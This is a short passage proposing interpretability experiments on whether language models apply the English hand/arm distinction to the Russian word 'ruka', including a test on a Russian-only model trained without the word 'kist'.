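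Words such as the Russian "ruka", which can mean either "hand" or "arm", would allow an easier test on existing models. Researchers could find features that distinguish "hand" from "arm" in English, then run Russian sentences through the model. Some sentences would make the meaning clear, such as one about putting a glove on a ruka, and others would leave it open. If a hand or arm feature were fully active even in the open sentences, the model would be applying the English distinction to the Russian word regardless of context. If these features became active only when the context made the meaning clear, the model would be keeping the finer distinction without applying it to every use of "ruka".

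Repeating the test on a model trained only on Russian would show whether the distinction depends on English. Russian does have a separate word for the hand, "kist", which researchers could remove from the training text. If the model still developed separate features for hands and arms, it would have inferred the distinction from what Russian speakers write about gloves, rings and sleeves.
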